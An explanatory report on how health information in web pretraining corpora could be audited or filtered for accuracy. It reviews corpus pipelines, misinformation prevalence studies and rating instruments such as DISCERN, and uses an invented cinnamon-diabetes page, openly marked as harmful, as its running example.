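# Measuring the quality of medical content in web-scale training corpora

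## What is medical content quality, and why does it matter for training data?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in a pretraining corpus, a collection of trillions of words. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, and part of it concerns health, including hospital leaflets, news stories, patient forums, journal articles and online vitamin shops. Medical content quality is the degree to which this health material is correct, complete, up to date and safe to follow. It matters because people ask these models health questions, and a model can repeat a bad page's advice to someone who never sees the page, who wrote it or whether it was selling something.

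Researchers began scoring health pages in the 1990s to help human readers. Their methods could also be used to audit a training corpus, by estimating how much of its medical content is wrong, or to filter it, by deciding which documents to remove. Both uses depend on what happens to a page before a model is trained on it.

### From web page to training text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl chooses pages by ranking addresses by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links. Its crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to block crawlers. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* points out that the archive is not a copy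 of the entire web and that most of its pages are in English. The ranking does not take the quality of medical advice into account, so a popular supplement shop is more likely to be included than a small clinic with few inbound links, even if the clinic's advice is sound.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining steps for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, many of them captured on repeat visits to the same page.

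Software first extracts the main text from a page's code and drops menus, advertisements and footers. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, which C4, RedPajama and the first version of Dolma used. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared that text with the output of two dedicated extraction tools and found that both tools raised the trained model's benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. But removing footers and sidebars can make the medical content harder to judge, because they are often where a site names its owner, medical reviewer or sponsor. According to Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, existing pipelines also do not retain a page's publication date.

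Rules then remove the obvious rubbish. Ettinger and colleagues blocked spam and adult sites, then dropped documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. This cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents, but none of the rules tested whether a text was true.

The first deduplication pass removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained. A second pass used MinHash, a technique that finds near-identical documents by comparing short runs of words, and kept only the most recently crawled document in each cluster. A third pass cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, which left 9.7 billion documents. Repetition on this scale is normal. For *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from crawls of 2013 to 2024, removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

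MinHash compares wording, so two articles that make the same false claim in different words both stay in the corpus. The deduplication procedure also affects whether an outdated page remains alongside its corrected version. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first tried deduplicating across all 96 of their snapshots. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in a test on one of these, a model trained on the text they had kept performed worse than one trained on the text they had removed. They chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately instead. FineWeb can therefore contain both a leaflet from 2014 and its corrected version from 2022, whereas the Dolma 3 procedure would keep only the later one if the two were similar enough to match.

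In the last steps, scoring and mixing, Ettinger and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics and scored each document's quality with a small classifier. They trained the classifier with chatbot conversations and answers to questions as positive examples and ordinary web text as negative ones. They then trained many tiny models on different blends of topics to find the best proportions, repeated the highest-scoring documents up to seven times, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion Common Crawl documents, about one in eighty of those they started with. Those documents supply 76.1% of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

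Six other corpora recur in research on training data. The sizes are those that Penedo and colleagues give.

| Corpus | What it is | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | English pages from one 2019 crawl, cleaned with simple rules about punctuation, length and banned words | 172 billion |
| The Pile | A collection of varied sources, whose web portion comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot | 340 billion |
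| RedPajama | A mixed collection whose web portion passed a classifier for Wikipedia-like text; a second version offers 84 snapshots with quality labels and leaves the filtering to the user | 20 trillion (second version, deduplicated) |
| SlimPajama | RedPajama without its short documents and near-duplicates | 627 billion |
| Dolma | The predecessor of Dolma 3, with rules for quality and a filter for toxic language | 3 trillion (web portion, version 1.6) |
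| FineWeb | Text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, with filters chosen by experiment | 15 trillion |

### Seven things called quality

People who build corpora mostly use "quality" to mean whatever raises a model's test scores. Penedo and colleagues judged each step of their pipeline by training small models with and without it and comparing their results on general benchmarks. This is a sensible way to build a general-purpose model, but it doesn't measure medical accuracy. Gan and colleagues compared four well-known pipelines and found that C4 and DataComp-LM do not address factual accuracy, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only in part, and none of the four accounts for whether a text is time-sensitive. Gan and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were promoting a rival pipeline that scores both, but their comparison agrees with the builders' own descriptions.

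In health research, "quality" covers at least seven separate properties. An invented page, modelled on 25 real ones, shows how widely a single page can vary across them. Keselman, Smith and colleagues (2019) collected the real pages for *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information in a Changing Digital Ecosystem* by searching Google for "diabetes", "reversal" and "natural". Dietary supplements, including cinnamon, were the most common remedy on those pages, most of which promised or strongly implied a complete recovery.

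Suppose a named nutritionist publishes "How cinnamon reverses type 2 diabetes". The page is dated last month, the prose is plain, and eight footnotes cite real journal articles. But the author promises that two capsules a day will cure the disease, leaves out side effects and every disappointing trial, and tells readers to stop taking metformin, a standard diabetes drug, once they feel better.

| Property | What it covers | The cinnamon page |
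|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with the best evidence at a stated date | Bad: the promised cure contradicts that evidence |
| Completeness | Whether the facts a reader needs are there | Bad: no side effects, no other treatments |
| Balance | Fair treatment of benefits, harms and alternatives | Bad: only favourable studies |
| Sourcing | Named author, references, disclosed interests | Good on the surface |
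| Currency | A recent date, and content that matches recent evidence | Good date, bad content |
| Readability | Whether a layperson can follow it | Good |
| Safety | What happens to someone who acts on it | Worst of all: a patient stops a needed drug |

Eysenbach (2000), in *A framework for evaluating e-health*, drew a line through this list. Gunther Eysenbach, a health informatics researcher, put disclosure, attribution, a displayed date and readability among the criteria that consumers can check for themselves. Accuracy, in which he included currency and completeness of content, needs an expert. The first group is cheap to score, and many established guidelines stay close to it: Keselman and colleagues note that they often address authority and currency and leave the content alone. Under such a guideline the cinnamon page does well. An unsigned, undated hospital handout with no references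 and correct advice does badly. (DISCERN, the best-known rating instrument, does include items on a treatment's risks and benefits.)

The cinnamon page would also pass the pipeline's initial rules, since it is in English, well punctuated and long enough. Extraction might make it look better by removing the banner that sells the capsules, which is the clearest clue to the author's motive.

### Accurate as of when, and against what?

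Eysenbach (2020) observed in *How to Fight an Infodemic* that experts usually need to judge accuracy against an evidence-based guideline or a systematic review (a study that gathers and weighs all the research on a question). The choice of standard may affect the result. Eysenbach's 2000 review covered 23 studies that had checked websites for accuracy or completeness. Ten used guidelines, and the more rigorous ones all concluded that much of the information was poor. Three relied on the investigator's own experience or opinion, and all three were favourable. The studies covered different topics, which may explain some of the difference.

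The standard for judging accuracy also changes over time. Eysenbach wrote in 2020 that "facts" early in a pandemic would be better called the best evidence at the time, and he pointed to the changing recommendations on masks and the drug hydroxychloroquine. An inaccurate claim is therefore best defined as a medical statement that contradicts the best evidence available at a stated date.

Anyone who examines a corpus has to choose, and state, the date of the evidence used to judge its pages. For the safety of a model's answers, today's evidence is the better standard. A model trained on crawls from 2013 to 2024 answers questions now, and it makes no difference to a patient that outdated advice was once correct. Judging a page by the evidence available when it appeared is fair to its author, and the publication date, where it can be recovered, should be kept to explain how an error arose.

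Many health claims have never been settled, because small trials conflict, national guidelines disagree, or nobody has tested the remedy. Some claims are true or false depending on what a word means. Keselman and colleagues explain that lifestyle changes and therapy can put type 2 diabetes into remission, but that, outside rare and extreme cases, the disease cannot be cured or reversed. Websites often call remission "reversal", which a reader may take to mean a cure. A rater who must mark "type 2 diabetes can be reversed" as true or false has to guess which sense the author meant. Raters should therefore have a third label for unsettled or ambiguous claims, so that they don't mark unproven claims as false.

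Omissions also need their own label. In 2002, Eysenbach and three colleagues published a systematic review of studies of health websites in *JAMA*. According to Digital Health, they criticised earlier claims that up to 90 per cent of online health information was "inaccurate", because those claims relied on misguided criteria such as incompleteness. By that standard, a page that omits a rare side effect would fail, and so would a page that tells diabetics to stop their medicine.

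### Infodemiology and the single page

Researchers agree that this line of research began with a 1997 *BMJ* survey of 41 web pages about treating a child's fever at home, which found that only a few gave complete and accurate information. Many similar studies followed. In 2002 Eysenbach named the field infodemiology, from "information" and "epidemiology". *Infodemics and infodemiology* reproduces his definition of it as "the study of the determinants and distribution of health information and misinformation". He added that it might help guide health professionals and patients to good information, and could be used to identify markers of high quality.

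The definition covers whole populations of documents, as epidemiology covers populations of people. Early tools were designed for someone looking at a single page. *Quality Management, Certification and Rating of Health Information on the Net* describes MedCERTAIN, Eysenbach's European project to teach consumers to recognise good information, persuade publishers to label their own sites, and let third parties attach machine-readable ratings. The European Commission's *eEurope 2002* (2002) offered a core set of simple quality criteria for health websites. Such a checklist can be very useful to a patient choosing between two pages or a publisher improving a site. Looking back in 2020, Eysenbach said the obstacles to labelling the whole web were its size, its constant change, and uncertainty about whether the approach would scale. He thought advances in language software might by then justify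 another attempt.

Researchers were slower to start counting across many pages. In *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, Eysenbach (2009) proposed measuring "information prevalence", the number of documents on a topic in a given pool, and ratios between topics. For example, 21.6 million web resources mentioned prostate cancer and 214 million mentioned cancer, a ratio of 10%. He also suggested tracking the ratio of anti-vaccination to pro-vaccination postings, but wrote that no sound method existed at the time for automatically tracking the prevalence of information that lowers vaccination rates. The total number of documents was also hard to determine, since search engines kept their totals secret and gave unreliable counts. An open training corpus removes this second difficulty because anyone can download it and count the documents.

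### Auditing and filtering

An audit measures a corpus as a whole, for example by estimating the percentage of its medical documents that contain an inaccurate claim, while a filter is used to decide whether to keep each document. The same rating method can be good enough for an audit but poor as a filter.

Suppose 50,000 of a million medical documents are inaccurate, and a rater catches 80% of the inaccurate ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). It flags 40,000 inaccurate documents and 95,000 sound ones, so an auditor who reported the share flagged would put the error rate at 13.5% instead of 5%. An auditor who knows the rater's error rates can correct this. If *x* documents are inaccurate, the expected number of flags is 0.8*x* + 0.1(1,000,000 − *x*), and setting this equal to 135,000 gives *x* = 50,000. The correction doesn't help a filter, which would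 delete 95,000 sound documents to remove 40,000 inaccurate ones, and leave 10,000 inaccurate ones in place. Only about 30% of the flagged documents are inaccurate, a share known as the rater's positive predictive value.

An auditor can also spend more on each document than a filter can. The auditor can draw a random sample of a few thousand documents and pay physicians to read them using guidelines, while a filter has to score every document. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to run one small classifier over FineWeb, and Gan and colleagues call the use of the strongest language models at the trillion-token scale prohibitively expensive. So a filter will usually rely on a less expensive substitute for expert judgement, whose errors tend to be concentrated in one kind of text. For example, a filter that rejected documents containing the phrase "miracle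 cure" would also remove articles that debunk miracle cures.

A filter can be useful without measuring accuracy, as long as a model trained on the remaining text gives safer answers, which developers can test directly. An audit depends entirely on the validity of its measurement, so if the raters were actually scoring pages on their footnotes and readability, the resulting percentage doesn't measure medical accuracy.

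An auditor must also decide which text to count. The Dolma 3 pool contains 9.67 billion web documents, and the final mix contains 3.15 billion, some repeated up to seven times. An estimate for the pool describes the crawled web after cleaning. To describe what the model learned from, the auditor has to sample the mix and count each document every time it appears.

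## How common is inaccurate health information online?

Nobody knows what share of the health information on the internet is wrong. Individual studies, usually of one subject on one platform, have reported shares from 0% to 98%. Since 2002, several teams have tried to combine such studies. Their reviews help show where false claims cluster, but they are easy to misquote because several of the best-known percentages measure something other than the share of pages or posts that are false.

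### Reviews of websites

A 2002 *JAMA* review by Eysenbach and three colleagues covered 79 studies of 5,941 websites and 1,329 single pages. It included only studies whose investigators had searched the web systematically for a particular kind of health information, rated what they found and reported quantitative results. In 55 of the studies (70%), the investigators concluded that quality was a problem; in 17 they were neutral, and in 7 they were positive.

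The 70% is the share of studies that reached a negative conclusion, not the share of websites that were bad. Investigators could also reach that conclusion for reasons other than accuracy, because they used 86 different criteria, including readability, design and references. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the seven positive studies had significantly weaker methods, which is a reason to give their conclusions less weight. They attributed the wide spread of results to differences in method, criteria, population and topic.

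Daraz, Morrow and colleagues (2019), in *Can Patients Trust Online Health Information?*, analyzed 149 studies from 2008 to 2017, which covered 11,785 websites. On DISCERN, the instrument used in most of the studies, websites typically scored in the bands the team called good or very good, and none reached excellent. Government sites scored highest at 71%, academic sites scored 62%, and media sites scored lowest at 44%. These results seem milder than the team's conclusion that the internet does not provide reliable health information for laypeople.

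None of these scores measures how often the information is wrong, and Daraz and colleagues list accuracy among the things DISCERN leaves out. They also report that only 18% of 5,583 websites held a certificate from the Health On the Net Foundation, which runs a code of ethics for site managers. But site owners have to apply for that certificate, and many owners of sound sites may never have done so.

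Even the review's most quotable figure, 37–79%, is unclear. In the abstract, it is the share of websites rated "good" on DISCERN, but in the results, the two numbers are the lowest and highest median scores across all the instruments. A score of 37% would fall in the review's own "poor" band.

Daraz and colleagues cite an older count from an international "surf day" that the US Federal Trade Commission organised in 1998. Searchers found 1,200 websites with incorrect or misleading claims about six diseases, including cancer and diabetes. Without the number of sites they looked at, this count can't be converted into a rate.

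### Reviews of social media

Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez (2021), in *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, reviewed 69 studies from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Of these, 29 used data from Twitter (now X) and 25 used data from YouTube. The review's table lists the share of posts with misinformation for each study that reported one, and these shares range from 0% to 98%.

The abstract of this review lists the percentage of its 69 studies that dealt with each subject. Vaccines were the subject of 22 studies (32%), followed by drugs and smoking (22%), noncommunicable diseases (19%), pandemics (10%), eating disorders (9%) and treatments (7%). The entry "vaccines (32%)" is easy to misread as the share of vaccine posts that are false.

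Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez (2021) give a misinformation rate of 43% for vaccines. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a later review by Kbaier, Kane and colleagues (2024), repeats this figure as the share of vaccine posts containing misinformation. The 2021 review's table gives figures for eighteen vaccine studies, ranging from 1% to 74% with a mean of 33% and a median of 30%, so 43% is not their average. Three of the eighteen have a figure of exactly 43%.

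The abstract's rates for eating disorders (36%) and medical treatments (30%) also each match a single study, the one with the highest rate in its group. The other two treatment studies that gave a figure found 0% and 2%. None of these rates is a reliable estimate for its subject.

Borges do Nascimento, Pizarro and colleagues (2022), in *Infodemics and health misinformation*, reviewed 17 published reviews, which included 1,034 primary studies. They wrote in their abstract that misinformation made up 0.2% to 28.8% of health-related material on social media. Only four of the 17 reviews dealt with the proportion of misinformation, and the range comes from just one of those four, so it does not reflect the full set of studies.

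*COVID-19-related misinformation on social media* (Gabarron, Oyeyemi and Wynn, 2021) covers only COVID-19 misinformation from the first months of the pandemic. Six of the 22 studies it reviewed reported a proportion of misinformation. One of the six sampled both Twitter and Weibo, a similar Chinese platform, so there are seven samples in total.

| Sample of COVID-19 posts, 2020 | Posts | Share with misinformation or jokes |
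|---|---|---|
| Twitter, one week in April | 212,846 | 0.2% |
| Facebook, eight days in March | 1,350 | 7.2% |
| Twitter, two days in February | 1,923 | 8.7% |
| Twitter, the same two days, another study | 942 | 10.6% |
| Weibo, the same two days | 1,923 | 10.7% |
| Twitter, ten days in March | 351 | 14.2% |
| Twitter, only tweets with more than five retweets | 673 | 28.8% |

Gabarron and colleagues counted jokes because a reader who takes a joke seriously may end up misinformed. They list humour as the type of misinformation in both the study with the lowest result and the study with the highest, so jokes about the virus may account for much of both figures. Averaging doesn't help, because the result depends heavily on the largest sample. Across all seven samples, 0.6% of the posts contained misinformation or jokes, but without the largest sample the share is 11.4%.

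In the body of their review, Borges do Nascimento and colleagues do tie the range to COVID-19, and they add others: 1–51% of posts about vaccines, 4–60% of posts about pandemics, and roughly 20–30% of YouTube videos about emerging infectious diseases. The 2021 review by Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez is among their 17, so where the two agree, they are partly drawing on the same studies. (They don't fully agree. Three vaccine studies in the 2021 table are above 51%.)

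### Why the range is so wide

The prevalence of misinformation varies widely by subject. Among the YouTube studies that Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez reviewed, two on medical treatments found misinformation in 0% and 2% of videos, compared with 33% for hypertension, 77% for prostate cancer and 98% in one study of drugs. The reviewers say the rates for surgery are low because official accounts and companies promoting their medical products post most of the videos. They included only studies that set out to examine misinformation, and researchers are more likely to do that for vaccines or cancer cures than for sprained ankles.

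Within a subject, results depend on how researchers find their sample. Keselman and colleagues found their diabetes pages by searching for "reversal" and "natural", which suited a study of dubious remedies but would be a poor way to estimate how much diabetes information is dubious. A popularity threshold can also bias a sample. The 28.8% figure for COVID-19 comes from tweets that had been retweeted more than five times, a sample that overrepresents false or funny tweets if they spread more easily than dull, accurate ones.

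The platform seems to matter less than the reviews suggest. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez conclude that misinformation was most prevalent on Twitter. But in their table, for vaccines, the subject with the most studies, the eight Twitter studies with a figure average 26% and the six YouTube studies average 37%. These averages are crude because they weight small and large studies equally. The YouTube results range from 11% to 65%, a much wider gap than the one between the two platforms' averages.

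Estimates also depend on what researchers count as misinformation. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez include any health claim that rests on anecdotal evidence, as well as claims that are false or misleading. A patient's truthful account of a side effect could qualify. For eating disorders, the studies they reviewed looked for posts that promote anorexia, for example by presenting it as a source of beauty. One post they quote recommends crunching ice to suppress hunger. Such posts can do serious harm, but many make no medical statement that evidence could contradict. A researcher who counted only statements that contradict the best evidence would get a lower figure from the same posts.

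### Pages, visits and people

Some researchers survey people about what they have seen instead of assessing posts. Çeleğen and Sarıöz (2026), in *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains*, combined eight surveys that asked people whether they had come across health misinformation on social media. The pooled result was 59%, with individual surveys ranging from 10% to 87%. I², the estimated share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 99.8%. Çeleğen and Sarıöz therefore warn against treating the 59% as a rate for any wider population.

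The details of the eight surveys support the warning. Three of them analyze the same US survey, the sixth Health Information National Trends Survey, so the pooled total of 22,780 participants counts many people more than once. One of those three analyses produced the 10%, while Çeleğen and Sarıöz give roughly 35% for the national survey's other results, presumably because the analysts used different questions or cut-offs. The 87% is the share of 387 people in Saudi Arabia, recruited online, who had come across at least one false claim from a list about dental health. A longer list would probably have given a higher share.

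HealthDay's *Most US Adults Report Health Related Engagement With Social Media* gives a similarly high figure, with 77.7% of US social media users believing that health information they had seen there was false or misleading. In all such surveys, people have to recognise misinformation to report it. Someone who believes that sunscreen causes cancer won't report a video making that claim, and may well report a dermatologist's correct denial as misinformation.

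Lyons, King and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, avoided this problem by recording what people opened. They combined a survey of 1,059 US adults with tracking data from their devices. According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, the tracking lasted four weeks and captured about 9 million URLs. The team identified 1,055 health websites in this data and judged 78 of them to have low credibility.

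The same four weeks of browsing give three different answers to the question of how common bad health information is:

| What the team counted | Low-credibility share |
|---|---|
| Health websites that participants visited | 7.4% (78 of 1,055) |
| Visits to health websites | 3% |
| Participants who visited at least one such site | 13% |

(The university's announcement gives the share of websites as 6.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.) A tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of the visits, and older adults made a disproportionate share.

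Even the 13% is far below the pooled survey result of 59%, partly because Lyons and colleagues looked at the web in general, while the surveys asked about social media. Another difference is that they rated whole websites, so they would miss an error on a respected hospital's site and count a correct page on a disreputable one.

The tracking also suggests that rating the first pages of search results, as the older research did, can miss many of the sites that the heaviest consumers of misinformation use. The University of Utah quotes Ben Lyons, the lead author, as saying that the team didn't see people reaching low-credibility sites through Google or Facebook. People went to them directly or clicked through from other low-credibility sites.

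### Newer figures for video and websites

Short video barely existed when the first social media studies appeared, and none of the 69 studies in the 2021 review covered TikTok. Recent results for TikTok vary as widely as the older ones for YouTube.

The highest rate comes from an Australian team that randomly sampled 1,000 posts from March 2024 to March 2025 by 100 health influencers on TikTok and Instagram. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 785 of the posts contained nutrition misinformation. Only about a quarter of the influencers had a meaningful background in nutrition, and almost all were selling something. In 2025, the Guardian asked academics and mental health professionals to review the top 100 TikTok videos with the "mental health tips" hashtag. They found misinformation in more than half, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Most "Mental Health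 Tips" on TikTok Are Wrong, New Study Finds* (2026).

Sunscreen videos did much better. *Most sunscreen content on TikTok is accurate* (Alvino, 2026) describes a University of Alberta study of nearly 1,000 of the most-viewed videos under five sunscreen hashtags. Of these, 87% promoted sunscreen. That figure doesn't quite measure accuracy, since a video can recommend mineral sunscreen while falsely calling the chemical kind toxic, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most health videos on TikTok are wrong. The videos with misinformation drew the most engagement, so a viewer's feed could contain more of it than a count of videos would suggest.

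The choice of accounts probably explains much of the gap between 78.5% and the sunscreen result. An influencer who sells supplements has a reason to alarm people about food, whereas anyone may post under a sunscreen hashtag. The term "health content" is also loosely defined. In *What Do Health and Wellness Influencers Post About?*, Yam (2026) found that just over half of health and wellness content on social media was about healthy living and about a third discussed medical topics, while 38% of posts promoted a product or service. A researcher who counted every workout video as health content would get a lower rate of medical misinformation than one who counted only posts about diseases and treatments.

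Newer figures for written material and websites are scarcer. In *Appropriate trust in online health information is associated with information platform* (2025), a study of patients at high cardiovascular risk, researchers rated 37.1% of 1,194 entries of online health information as poor or very poor, 32.2% as fair and 30.8% as good or excellent. That looks worse than the "good" average that Daraz and colleagues reported for websites up to 2017, but the two teams used different rating bands and sampled different material. Both also scored quality rather than accuracy.

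These studies can't show whether online health information has become better or worse. Estimates from the older YouTube studies of vaccines alone ranged from 11% to 65%, and the new TikTok results differ in platform, subject and kind of account. To detect a trend, somebody would have to repeat an old study with the same search terms, sampling rules and definition, and judge each set of pages by the evidence available when it was published.

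### What people see and what a crawler collects

An auditor can't safely apply one of these percentages, such as the 33% average for vaccine posts, to all the health documents in a pretraining corpus. The first obstacle is that the corpus covers a different mix of subjects. Suppose it holds a million health documents, of which 20,000 are about heavily disputed subjects. If 40% of those and 2% of the rest are inaccurate, researchers who study only the disputed subjects will report 40%, while the share for all the health documents is 2.8%. Of the 27,600 inaccurate documents, 19,600 would be about subjects the researchers never looked at.

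Another obstacle is that most of the studies sample what people are likely to see, such as the top search results, the most-viewed videos or tweets that others have passed on. Common Crawl collects pages whether or not anyone reads them. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (2025), which used tracking data much like those of Lyons and colleagues, recorded 9.7 million web addresses from participants' browsing. Only 1.9 million were distinct, so participants opened each page about five times on average. A single Common Crawl snapshot has more than a thousand times as many pages. The rest include shop listings, abandoned blogs and pages that rank far down in search results, which infodemiologists have had little reason to rate.

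Unread pages could have a higher or lower error rate than the pages in these studies. They will be worse if search engines are good at promoting reliable sites, but may be better if false claims attract attention. In the tracking data from Lyons and colleagues, low-credibility sites made up a smaller share of visits than of websites, whereas on TikTok the sunscreen videos with misinformation got a disproportionately large share of engagement. There is no standard way to convert between figures weighted by attention and figures that count every page equally.

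Repeated posts also affect exposure and training corpora differently. One of the COVID-19 studies in the review by Gabarron and colleagues found 100 tweets with misinformation, which users had retweeted 59,955 times. A measure of exposure should count every retweet, but a deduplicated corpus would contain each tweet at most once. It might contain none of them, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt can't collect posts from a platform that blocks it. Much social media content also isn't text. More than 80% of the influencer posts in the Australian study were videos, and a text corpus could contain only their captions or transcripts.

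Finally, most of the studies label a whole post or video as misinformation regardless of how much of it is accurate, so their figures don't measure the share of text that is inaccurate. A 3,000-word article on diabetes with one false sentence about cinnamon counts as one inaccurate document, and so does a ten-word post that says only that cinnamon cures diabetes. But the article also adds a great deal of accurate text to a training corpus.

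## What do the rating instruments score, and can they be trusted?

When health researchers call a website "poor" or "good", they have usually scored it with a rating instrument, a checklist with rules for awarding points. To be useful for auditing a training corpus, an instrument has to be reliable, meaning that independent raters give the same page roughly the same score, and valid, meaning that the score reflects whether the medical content is accurate. The best-known instruments are fairly reliable when similar experts use them, but much less valid as tests of accuracy. DISCERN's designers warned users about this from the start.

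### DISCERN, question by question

A team in Oxford developed DISCERN in the 1990s, with funding from the British Library and the National Health Service. They asked a panel of doctors, patient representatives, journalists and others to analyse leaflets on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, then turned the panel's criteria into questions. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) tells raters to read the whole publication before answering each question on a scale from 1 (a definite no) to 5 (a definite yes). Questions 1–8 cover the publication's reliability, questions 9–15 cover its information on treatment, and question 16 is an overall rating.

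The table shows how the invented cinnamon page, whose author promises to cure type 2 diabetes and tells readers to stop taking metformin, would score on the questions. For this example, the page also clearly states its purpose at the start and explains how cinnamon is meant to act on insulin. The scores are illustrative, but they follow Charnock's rules.

| Question | What earns a high score | Cinnamon page |
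|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | A statement at the start of what the page covers and who it is for | 5 |
| 2. Aims achieved | All the promised information | 5 |
| 3. Relevance | Realistic advice on questions readers might ask | 3 |
| 4. Sources | References in the text and a matching list at the end | 5 |
| 5. Dates | A date for every source | 5 |
| 6. Balance | A range of evidence, without promotion or scare tactics | 1 |
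| 7. Further help | Details of other reading or organisations | 5 |
| 8. Uncertainty | A clear mention of gaps or disagreements in the evidence | 1 |
| 9. Mechanism | How each treatment works | 5 |
| 10. Benefits | At least one benefit of each treatment | 5 |
| 11. Risks | At least one risk of each treatment | 1 |
| 12. No treatment | What happens to people who go untreated | 1 |
| 13. Quality of life | Effects on daily life and relationships | 1 |
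| 14. Choice | A clear sign that other treatments exist | 2 |
| 15. Shared decisions | Points to discuss with a doctor or family | 1 |
| 16. Overall | A judgement based on the other answers | 3 |

The page gets full marks for benefits because question 10 only requires the author to mention one. Charnock's examples of top answers include a promise that "the treatment will provide a complete cure within a few weeks". The page also gets points for its footnotes three times, for sources, dates and further help. They count as further help because Charnock accepts a reference list as further reading.

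Charnock didn't intend raters to add up the answers. *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2005) explains that the original measure of quality was the overall rating, and that later researchers began using totals. The usual bands for a total out of 80 are very poor (16–26), poor (27–38), fair (39–50), good (51–62) and excellent (63–80). The cinnamon page, which tells diabetics to stop their medicine, scores 49, near the top of "fair". Adding one sentence warning that the capsules may cause mild heartburn would raise its score on question 11 from 1 to 5 and its total to 53, moving the page into the "good" band with its advice to diabetics unchanged.

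Researchers don't apply the bands consistently either. *The Quality of Internet Websites for People Experiencing Psychosis* (Wilhelm, Handley and colleagues, 2022) added up the first 15 questions, for a maximum of 75. *Quality Assessment of Medical Institutions' Websites Regarding Prescription Drug Misuse* (Oyama, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) added up all 16, for a maximum of 80, but used the same cut-offs. A page with 48 points on the first 15 questions and 3 on the last would be "fair" in the first study and "good" in the second.

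In *Large language models and child mortality*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 25 common questions about the leading causes of death in young children, and four paediatricians scored the answers. Yang and colleagues took the median DISCERN total of 34 as a sign of generally high reliability, but they did not use the usual bands, under which 34 is "poor".

### Shorter checklists and badges

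The JAMA benchmarks, which the journal *JAMA* published in 1997, are much quicker to apply. A rater looks for four things and gives a point for each:

- authorship: who wrote the page, with their affiliations and credentials
- attribution: references or sources for the content
- disclosure: who owns and pays for the site, and any conflicts of interest
- currency: when the owner posted and updated the content

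A rater can do all this without reading the medical advice. The cinnamon page would score at least 3, and 4 if the nutritionist disclosed that they sell the capsules.

Official pages can do badly on the same test. Stern, Georgsson and Carlsson (2021), in *Quality of web-based information at the beginning of a global pandemic*, rated 76 Swedish websites with advice on preventing COVID-19 or treating it at home. Government agencies and health services ran 36 of them, yet the median score was 0 out of 4. The study also used QUEST, a weighted checklist with a maximum of 28 points, on which the median site got full marks for currency. Two checklists can therefore give sharply different results even on whether a page is properly dated.

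To award the HONcode certificate, reviewers at the Health On the Net Foundation checked each applicant's site against eight principles, such as naming qualified authors, citing sources, protecting privacy and separating advertising from content. Approved sites could display a logo, and in most studies the rater recorded only whether it was there. The foundation ended the scheme in December 2022, so a logo on a page captured since then shows only that the owner has not removed it. A text corpus would also not contain the logo, because it is an image.

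HONcode outlasted most rival rating instruments for health websites. In *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information*, Gagliardi and Jadad (2002) searched for awards and seals of approval displayed on health websites, and over about five years found 98 rating instruments behind them. Of the 51 that were new since their first search, 11 came from organisations whose websites had disappeared, 35 had no published criteria, and only 5 gave enough information to assess. Neither those 5 nor the 6 from the earlier search that could still be assessed seemed to have been validated. These findings concern instruments behind website badges, so they don't count against DISCERN, which its developers did test.

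Researchers introduced the Global Quality Score, a single rating from 1 to 5, in 2007 to assess websites about inflammatory bowel disease. A page gets a 1 if it is badly organised, lacks most of the important information and would not help a patient, and a 5 if its organisation, coverage and usefulness to patients are all excellent. Accuracy can affect the score if the rater knows the subject, but the scale does not require the rater to check any claims.

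PEMAT, the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, measures whether people can understand a text and act on it. The version for printed material has 24 items, 17 on understandability and 7 on actionability. The rater agrees or disagrees with each item that applies, and the score is the percentage agreed with. Yang and colleagues found median scores of 77% for understandability and 0% for actionability, though some of their questions, such as "birth asphyxia meaning", call for little or no action. The cinnamon page would score well on actionability because "take two capsules a day" is a clear instruction.

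### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because raters who fail most pages will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 pages. Both pass 5 pages, both fail 85, and they disagree about the other 10, with each rater passing 5 that the other fails. They therefore agree on 90% of the pages. But each rater fails 90 pages, so if they had assigned their marks at random, both would fail a page 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would pass it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82% agreement.

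Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.44 in this example reflects a real problem. Of the 15 pages that at least one rater passed, the two raters agreed on only 5.

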